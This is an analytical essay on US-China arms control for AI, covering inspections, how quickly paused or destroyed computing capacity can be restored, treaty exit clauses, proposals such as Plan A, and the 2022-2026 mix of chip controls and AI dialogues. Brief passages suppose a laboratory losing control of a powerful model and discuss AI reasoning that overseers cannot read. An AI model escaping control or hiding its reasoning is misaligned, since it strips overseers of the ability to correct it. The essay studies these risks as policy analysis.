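Another option is to give inspectors limited physical access. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at former missile plants could weigh trucks as they left, and sometimes x-ray them, but could not enter the plants. Inspectors outside a data centre could measure its power use, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to rule out forbidden training. If nothing else gave enough assurance, their proposed treaty would require the chips to be switched off, which inspectors can confirm without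 learning any secrets. The owner would lose the chips' civilian uses too. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma for arms control, since almost all technology has both civilian and military uses.

The treaty also relies on reciprocal access. American and Chinese inspectors would both be present at any training run large enough to need approval, wherever it took place, and either could block it. They could examine data under supervision but not take copies away, and military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Reciprocity gives each government a way to retaliate if the other misuses its access, but the risks remain unequal. The country with better algorithms has more to lose from theft, and the one with fewer data centres has more to lose from an attack. Looser rules for military sites would protect secrets, but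 those sites are also where a rival would most expect to find a hidden project.

According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at a third or more. Governments that feared an AI race as much might accept similar inspections, but a government that doubted the danger would have little reason to let foreign inspectors near its most valuable technology.

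## How far restraint can be undone, and why that cuts both ways

A government that detects cheating still has to restart its own programme before the cheater gains an advantage. How quickly it can do that depends on what it gave up. It could resume a paused training run almost at once, but it might need years to replace chips it had destroyed. Reversibility, meaning how quickly and completely a state can undo its restraint, therefore protects a state that holds back. It also makes the restraint less reassuring, because a greedy state gives up very little by stopping something it can quickly restart.

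Suppose a greedy state could gain 6 points by pretending to hold back and later exploiting its rival, but would lose 1 point for each month it spent restoring what it had given up. It would pretend if restoring it took less than six months. A security-seeking state expects restraint to be worth 4 points, but sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival will cheat, in which case it would lose 1 point for each month it spent rebuilding. It can therefore accept restraint that takes up to eight months to undo. Only restraint that takes between six and eight months to undo would deter the greedy state from pretending and still be acceptable to the security-seeking state. If the prospect of a decisive advantage raised the greedy state's gain to 10 points, no restraint would meet both conditions.

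When both sides give up the same thing, slow rebuilding delays the cheat as well as its victim. Suppose a breakout takes six months of work once the cheat has its equipment back. If both sides need a year to rebuild, the cheat needs 18 months to break out and the victim can restart in 12, which leaves a response window of six months. The window is still six months if both sides can rebuild in one month. It shrinks if the cheat has a hidden reserve of equipment and can skip the rebuilding.

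| Time needed to restart | Response window if both must rebuild | Response window if the cheat has a hidden reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | None |

A small reserve would matter less, because six months of work would take longer with fewer chips. But a government that cannot rule out a large reserve takes a much greater risk by destroying its equipment than by switching it off.

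### From days to years

The table ranks some forms of AI restraint by how long a determined government would need to undo them. Most of these times are rough estimates.

| Form of restraint | Time to undo | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Paused training run | Hours to days | Estimate, if the developer saved the half-trained model |
| Idle or monitored chips | Days to weeks | Estimate, if the owner controls the site |
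| Dispersed staff | Several months | Estimate |
| Cancelled data centre | 4 to 12 months | Fastest build times cited by Finke |
| Destroyed chips | A year or two, or longer if the chip factories are gone too | Estimate |

The construction times are best cases. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the shortest planned build for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve. Both figures depend on chips being available to fill the building.

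A state may also be able to undo its restraint quickly but not completely. Suppose two countries start with equal computing power. One switches off its chips and buys no more for two years, while the other's stock doubles every six months, the rate Gan assumes. The first country could switch its chips back on within days, but it would have only a sixteenth of its rival's computing power.

Some steps are permanent. A government cannot recall a method that its researchers have published, or model weights that people around the world have downloaded. Publication could reassure a rival that feared a secret lead, but the rival would keep the knowledge if relations broke down. Deleting a model offers limited reassurance, because nobody can prove that no copy remains.

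### The race to rearm

Thomas Schelling studied the same problem in nuclear disarmament. In his 1962 article "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", he argued that disarmed countries would still have to deter each other, because they would still know how to make weapons. They could therefore race to rearm, and the stability of a disarmed world would depend on how much a country could gain by starting first.

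Schelling returned to the argument in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) quotes at length. In September 1939 the United States had almost none of the munitions it later used in the Second World War, which delayed its entry but did not prevent it. If no country had nuclear weapons, Schelling wrote, a difference in how fast two rivals could rebuild them might be decisive, whether rebuilding took days or months. Each side would try above all to protect its own nuclear facilities and wreck the other's, and saboteurs or ordinary explosives might be enough to wreck them.

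In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) suggested describing a country's nuclear capability as a schedule of how many weapons it could make by what date. The United States had needed about five years to build its first two, while India, having already tested a device, might need only weeks. He thought responsible governments would hide some bomb material and assume that others had done the same, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer. In a crisis, the first to rearm could attack its rivals' facilities or demand their surrender. Rivals might avoid this, he thought, by quickly agreeing to rebuild small arsenals together under the inspectors who had been checking their disarmament.

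Some invented payoffs show why the reward for going first matters so much. Suppose continued restraint is worth 10 to each side. If a race begins, the side that restarts first gets 4 and the other gets 3. A state should then wait unless it thinks its rival is at least 86 per cent likely to restart. If going first is instead worth 8 and going second −10, it should restart as soon as that chance passes 10 per cent. Its rival faces the same choice, so each has reason to worry that the other will restart out of fear.

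The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that Schelling relied too heavily on the idea that a country with a handful of nuclear weapons could rule a world that had none. If a handful would not give it that power, countries would have less reason to rearm first. The same doubt applies to AI, where a short head start may not bring a decisive advantage.

Two states with large amounts of idle computing power could end up in the kind of race Schelling described. Each could restart within weeks, and neither could easily tell a precaution from a breakout. Schelling pointed out that in 1914 a country got ready for war by taking the same steps it would take to launch one. Similarly, a government that powered up its chips and recalled its researchers because it feared its rival was cheating would look much like a government that was cheating.

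He thought the safest weapons were those that could survive a surprise attack, because their owner could wait and check an ambiguous warning. A dispersed reserve of chips might give a government the same freedom to wait. But it would be harder for inspectors to monitor, and a greedy state could use it for a breakout. Chips gathered in a few monitored sites would be easier to sabotage, which would give each side more reason to act early in a crisis.

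### Three ways to design an exit

Recent proposals for limiting AI differ in how much capacity they leave in place and how they expect the restraint to end.

| | Staged treaty | Plan A | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states keep | Their chips, in monitored sites, and today's AI | A growing stock of chips and a shared stock of published algorithms | Their chips, and training runs below a limit |
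| What ends the restraint | Evidence that governments can develop superintelligence safely | A planned restart in 2040 | Safety conditions agreed within five years, or a decision to terminate |
| What slows or announces withdrawal | Monitoring, sanctions and possible disruption | The rival's power to disable or destroy data centres | Four months' notice |

The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 would phase in its restrictions. At first only the United States and China would sit on its governing council, so they could change its terms quickly. People could keep using existing AI systems. The restrictions would last until governments could develop superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Finke lists some of the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for relaxing them, including a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work and a cautious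 development project under global monitoring.

A state that left the treaty would still have its chips, unless others disabled them, and could probably start training again within weeks. The ban on research would slow it down more, because it would have few new algorithms to use.

Plan A leaves far more capacity in place. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 and wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and says that in its scenario superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the group wants research on aligning and controlling AI to continue, and prefers this to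 a complete and permanent pause.

From about 2030, the plan holds back software improvements while the number of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power would let AI improve itself about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, progress that would once have taken a year could take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same progress could take less than a day. Companies would also have to publish their new algorithms, including those the governments considered too dangerous to use, so a cheat could adopt them all at once.

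This makes Schelling's race much more dangerous, and the plan relies on a drastic threat to prevent it. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips run only while China keeps sending encrypted permission. China puts its data centres in Canada, and its chips need the same permission from the United States. If either government catches the other cheating, it withholds permission and destroys the other's data centres.

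Forethought doubts that a government would detect a rival's cheating and carry out its threat to destroy the rival's data centres fast enough. A delay of a few days could be too long, and the rival might copy its models and algorithms elsewhere first. The threatening government would also expect to lose its own data centres in return. To prevent a quick recovery, each side would have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots as well, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

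China would have a further reason to hesitate. Under the plan, it has a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. But each country also keeps some chips in storage that the threat does not cover, and China's stock is only about a tenth of America's. Carrying out the threat would therefore leave China much further behind. Suppose that would bring China a loss of 40, while an unchecked race might bring a loss of 100. China should then destroy the data centres only if it thinks the chance of the larger loss is above 40 per cent, and a new leader who was less worried about AI might refuse.

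Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. That would remove the hesitation but make any false alarm disastrous. Even a 0.1 per cent monthly chance of a false alarm would add up to about 6 per cent over a five-year pause.

The five years are themselves a problem, because in Gan's main example the shrinking response window ends cooperation in less than 19 months. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that Plan A explains in detail how to monitor and destroy computing power but has no real procedure for making decisions. The two governments would need one to decide whether a restart in 2040 was safe.

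Forethought leans towards starting by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, rather than the reverse. Governments could add chips later if needed, whereas owners would fiercely resist destroying chips they already had. A freeze would also stop computing power from growing, which would otherwise make a sudden restart faster each year. However, hidden projects could copy better software more easily than they could obtain chips. The AI might also be harder to check, because better software may produce smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read, while adding chips allows large models that reason in readable text.

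Which risk is worse depends partly on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. A pause that collapsed into a faster race would add little danger if an ordinary race were almost certain to end in disaster, but it could leave everyone much worse off if the original risk were 10 per cent.

Finke's July 2026 analysis assumes weaker enforcement, in which no signatory can switch off another's AI and states comply mainly to protect their reputations. The agreement would limit the computing power used in training, but better data and algorithms would still produce some progress. During the agreement's first five years, a new organisation would propose safety conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, misuse and social upheaval. If governments could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

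A greedy state could manipulate such conditions. Finke warns that someone might deliberately cause AI accidents to keep the restrictions in force. A state that was secretly catching up would have a strong reason to do so. A leader that wanted to race again could instead press experts to declare AI safe too soon. Requiring governments to approve the conditions makes it harder for one side to impose its own terms, but it also lets either side block approval.

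A state could leave early by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period for the case where a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to match the signatories and is starting to build a data centre. It may be too short when one signatory leaves and the other has to respond. A state with idle chips could respond within four months, but one that had cancelled its data centres would need at least that long just to rebuild one.

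### What exit clauses can do

Notice of withdrawal warns others about a state that leaves openly, but not about one that cheats in secret. It also offers little protection if the departing state can spend the notice period preparing to race. The period would delay that state only if inspectors stayed and the limits remained in force throughout.

Notice of withdrawal has worked very differently in past treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice, a long warning even for navies that needed years to build a battleship. That would be much too long for an AI agreement if a breakout could succeed within one year, because a state would remain bound long after it had reason to leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and left in 2003, though many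 other members still do not accept that it left lawfully.

Many treaties allow withdrawal only after "extraordinary events", but the departing state usually decides what counts. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Even an AI agreement with no exit clause might not hold a state. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can justify withdrawal, and Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement approached the frontier of AI.

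### Short renewable terms or long fixed ones

A short commitment requires less trust. If a government would lose one unit for each month its rival exploited it, and could not respond until the term ended, it would risk at most 6 units in a six-month agreement and 60 in a five-year one. Each renewal would also give it a chance to adjust the limits and the deadline for detecting cheating as technology changed.

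A greedy state, however, would find short terms easy to accept and would often have a chance to prepare for their end. If developers do not think an agreement will continue, Finke expects them to use its final months to get ready. If they needed three months each time, preparation would take up a quarter of a one-year term but only a twentieth of a five-year one. A rival might also refuse to renew once it had gained enough from the restraint.

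Long terms would reduce the number of such moments, but they would bind governments whose leaders, fears and relative strength might change. A state that had good reasons to leave but no lawful way out could be more tempted to cheat. Long terms also need firmer limits on chips. If each side's computing power doubled every six months during a five-year pause, each would end the pause with 1,024 times as much, ready for use in a race.

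Renewal can fail too. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it only days before it was due to expire in February 2021, and Russia later suspended its participation. The treaty ended in February 2026, leaving the two countries without formal limits on their strategic weapons for the first time in more than fifty years, according to the Singapore research institute RSIS.

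A rolling commitment would avoid some of these problems. Suppose two governments agreed to pause indefinitely, with either free to leave on six months' notice. Neither would know the final day more than six months ahead unless it planned to leave itself, and neither would have to trust the other for five years. If each could restart in two months, the side that received notice would have time to prepare, as long as both kept to the limits until the notice expired. This seems a better start than a long fixed term for rivals with little trust. They could lengthen the notice period, or move from switching chips off to dismantling them, once inspectors could show that neither side had a large hidden reserve.

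## How the United States and China have mixed restriction with reassurance

The United States and China have taken both hostile and reassuring steps, often within weeks of each other. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips. Since 2024 the two governments have also given each other assurances about keeping people in control of weapons and AI. These steps fall short of an agreement to pause AI development, so neither country has had to plan how to leave one.

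### Chip controls and the nuclear understanding

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slower chips for the Chinese market.

The controls reduced American companies' sales. A greedy state would gladly have accepted those losses to slow its rival, but so might a state that only feared Chinese weapons. The controls exposed the United States to little immediate danger, though they gave China a strong reason to build its own chips. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said in September that the country must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of protecting its technological hegemony, and in December China complained to the World Trade Organization. American officials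 described the controls as a defence against China's military, but Sullivan's remark made the Chinese interpretation easier to believe.

The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials protested against US restrictions.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The United States had already made it in 2022 alongside Britain and France, so it was new only for China. Even for China, the promise was easy to make, because greedy states also want to avoid an accidental nuclear war. Neither side opened its command systems to the other, so neither could check that the other was complying.

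Just over two weeks later, the United States restricted sales to China of the advanced memory that AI chips need and added 140 companies and other organisations to its trade blacklist. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. Neither government withdrew the nuclear commitment.

Washington has also loosened its controls. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than those it had been allowed to sell there, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Beijing should have learned more about American intentions from this than from any other American move, because a greedy state would have been very reluctant to strengthen its rival's AI. China could also use the chips to catch up. But Washington had another motive in the revenue,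 and China has shown little interest. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing "a paucity of orders" as China tries to develop its own chips. Beijing may have seen the offer as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

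Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, both governments said they wanted a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and found that the governments meant different things by the phrase. Washington presented the summit as a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists considered the promise of the new consultation channels uncertain.

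The second meeting, in Washington from 23 to 25 September, produced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, both describing a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout.

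The two governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details.

Joining the dialogue and the channel required little more than officials' time from each government. A greedy state could join just as easily, report harmless incidents and keep quiet about the rest. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Without such rules, each side reveals only what it chooses to. The channel could still help prevent retaliation over an accident.

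Chinese reactions to American interest in talks changed over the summer. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was winning the AI race. They read a friendly move as a sign of weakness, which the deterrence model warns a rival may do. After the September agreement, China Economic Net's *Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI* (2026) welcomed the dialogue as a regular forum for managing risks but complained that technology barriers raise costs for everyone. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability last.

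It is unclear whether the dialogue has formally met. The White House said that the next exchange would be "by November", and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the "next round" would be in November. Both phrases imply an earlier round. That may have been the trade talks in New York on 20 September, where officials also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 8 October, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, and she told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *When will the first meeting of the China-US AI dialogue be held?* By early December, neither government seems to have announced that a separate round had taken place. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was not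 a working session of experts.

### A new restriction on the day of the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also warned that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The speech carried almost no risk for him, and a greedy government could have given it too. Exchanging testing methods would be riskier, since some tests show how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

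Six days later the Commerce Department filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely by renting computing power abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Data centres now need licences for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Sellers also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

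The rule hurts American chip sellers and countries that Washington would like to keep as customers. A greedy American government would accept that harm more readily than a security-seeking one, so the rule cannot reassure Beijing. It also does little to make the United States more vulnerable, apart from the risk of Chinese retaliation.

Chinese officials objected at once. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry's complaint that the rule ran counter to what the two sides had agreed. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). However, the published September commitments on AI covered a dialogue and a channel, with no promise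 to leave chip controls alone, so Beijing's complaint seems to rest on its wider idea of strategic stability. Liu had noticed this kind of disagreement in May.

China went ahead with the meeting. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China gave up little by welcoming him this way, so the gesture is weak evidence of its plans for AI, but it shows that Xi was willing to separate the relationship from the chip dispute.

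The day after the meeting, Bessent said that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made by AI, but later spoke only of "major" operations. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong 2026), does not mention such an agreement. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

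| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expects it | Not in the September statement or Xinhua's Shenzhen account |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Xi's general call for human control |

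Perhaps the leaders agreed and Xinhua chose to report it vaguely, or perhaps Bessent presented a shared sentiment as a commitment. Even if Bessent is right, the commitment resembles the nuclear one, because an aggressive government would also want its officers to approve major attacks. It could satisfy the promise by having someone approve a machine's plan within seconds. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

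### What the leaders said about rules

Neither leader has publicly offered the other a limit on AI development. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, he called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

Xi spoke about control and coordination, and his officials have said more about rules. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that on 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about the agreement on 16 November, Mao Ning said that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups,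 according to Zeng's *Foreign ministry: China and the US remain in communication about a leaders' meeting* (2026).

China's enthusiasm for rules is weak evidence of its aims, because a country that is behind and excluded from American supply chains would benefit from rules that gave it a voice and slowed the country ahead. Trump's reluctance is somewhat better evidence, because a president who says he puts staying ahead before new restrictions gives his rival reason to worry, but it doesn't show what he would do with the lead.

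### The dispute over distillation

The two governments also disagree about Chinese companies' distillation of American models. Before the May summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported.

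Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to a Reuters investigation in November. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

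The accusations are hard to interpret as evidence of Washington's intentions. Washington risked little by making them, except perhaps revealing what its agencies could detect, and a greedy government would have made them just as readily. The copying is equally hard to interpret, because a Chinese company would want to copy a better model whether its government sought dominance, safety or only economic growth.

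A Chinese crackdown on distillation would reveal more about China's intentions, because it would slow the country's progress, and a government that hoped to overtake the United States would be the least willing to accept that. American companies could partly verify the crackdown by watching how customers used their models, although users can conceal their identities with false accounts. Ending distillation while the chip controls remained would leave China more vulnerable, which may be one reason it has not offered to do so.

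### Does the American lead make talking safe?

On one reading, the restrictions and the reassurances support each other. The controls preserve an American lead, which allows Washington to talk without much fear of being cheated. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, and that competition would not affect the military understanding. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the remote-access rule would help protect America's lead. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the conservative Heritage Foundation expected future engagement to manage tensions and test China's commitments while the competition continued.

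Two Chinese sources agree that rivals can talk while they compete, though neither argues that American controls make the talks safer. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, considers strategic trust in AI unrealistic for now, and recommends limited cooperation on accidents, misuse and crisis communication to reduce the chance of miscalculation. Fudan University (2026) thinks that the May summit made dialogue on AI more pragmatic.

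The talks held so far hardly depend on America's lead, because a government loses very little if its rival listens politely and reveals nothing. The lead would matter more in talks about actual restraint, but the controls have opposite effects on the two sides' willingness to accept it. Suppose each country's gain from mutual restraint, G, is 1. If a larger lead reduces America's loss from exploited restraint, L, from 3 to 1, the trust America needs falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If falling further behind raises China's L from 1 to 3, the trust China needs rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Both governments must agree to restraint, so a policy that makes it safer for one may not make an agreement more likely.

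On the other reading, the controls convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a cover for holding China back. Xiao writes that many in China see the language of security as hiding an intention to contain the country. He adds that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust, while Chinese diplomats more often treat trust as a precondition for cooperation. If so, a restriction imposed during talks is especially damaging. Chinese commentators had predicted in July that Washington would tighten its controls, and it did so with the November rule.

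American sources also give this reading some support. Berkowitz recalls that Trump has said the main thing in the AI race is beating China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the remote-access rule, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. Bessent's department was therefore preparing a new restriction while he was promoting the dialogue. A defender of the first reading could reply that the department was sensibly pursuing both as parts of a single policy. Domestic politics may also explain the timing, since Morrison Foerster notes that people expected Congress to scrutinise how the administration handled chips reaching China.

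Xi's decision to go ahead with the meeting suggests that the controls have not persuaded Beijing to give up on talks. It does not show that Beijing believes American assurances, because China also wanted lower tariffs and a longer trade truce, and would have had reason to keep talking even if it thought the AI dialogue was empty. Beijing's public protests are also weak evidence of what it privately believes, since it would denounce the controls whether they frightened or merely annoyed it.

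A more serious problem with the mix is that China doesn't know what would get the controls relaxed. Suppose it sees a 90 per cent chance of tighter restrictions if it ignores American concerns and an 80 per cent chance if it meets them. With the earlier figures of 50 for the harm and 20 for the burden of complying, meeting those concerns would reduce the expected harm by only 5, which is less than the burden. Conditional restraint requires each side to say what would make it relax or tighten its restrictions. China's threat of countermeasures did include a condition, but it was that Washington abandon the whole rule.

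### How far the moves should change either side's mind

None of the assurances is much of a costly signal. Suppose that 95 per cent of security-seeking governments and 90 per cent of greedy ones would join an AI dialogue with an incident channel. An American government that initially saw a 50 per cent chance that China was security-seeking should raise that estimate only to about 51 per cent if China joined.

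The remote-access rule is probably stronger evidence than the dialogue, and it points the other way. If 60 per cent of security-seeking governments in Washington's position would have issued the rule, and 90 per cent of greedy ones, China's trust should fall from 0.5 to 0.4. American participation in the dialogue would then raise it only to about 0.41. These percentages are invented, and someone who thinks almost any American government would have closed the loophole should treat the rule as weaker evidence.

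The incident channel could reveal more about a government's intentions once that government uses it. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a powerful model and Beijing promptly told Washington, Beijing would be disclosing a weakness and something about how advanced its AI was. A government planning a surprise would have more reason than others to keep such an accident secret.
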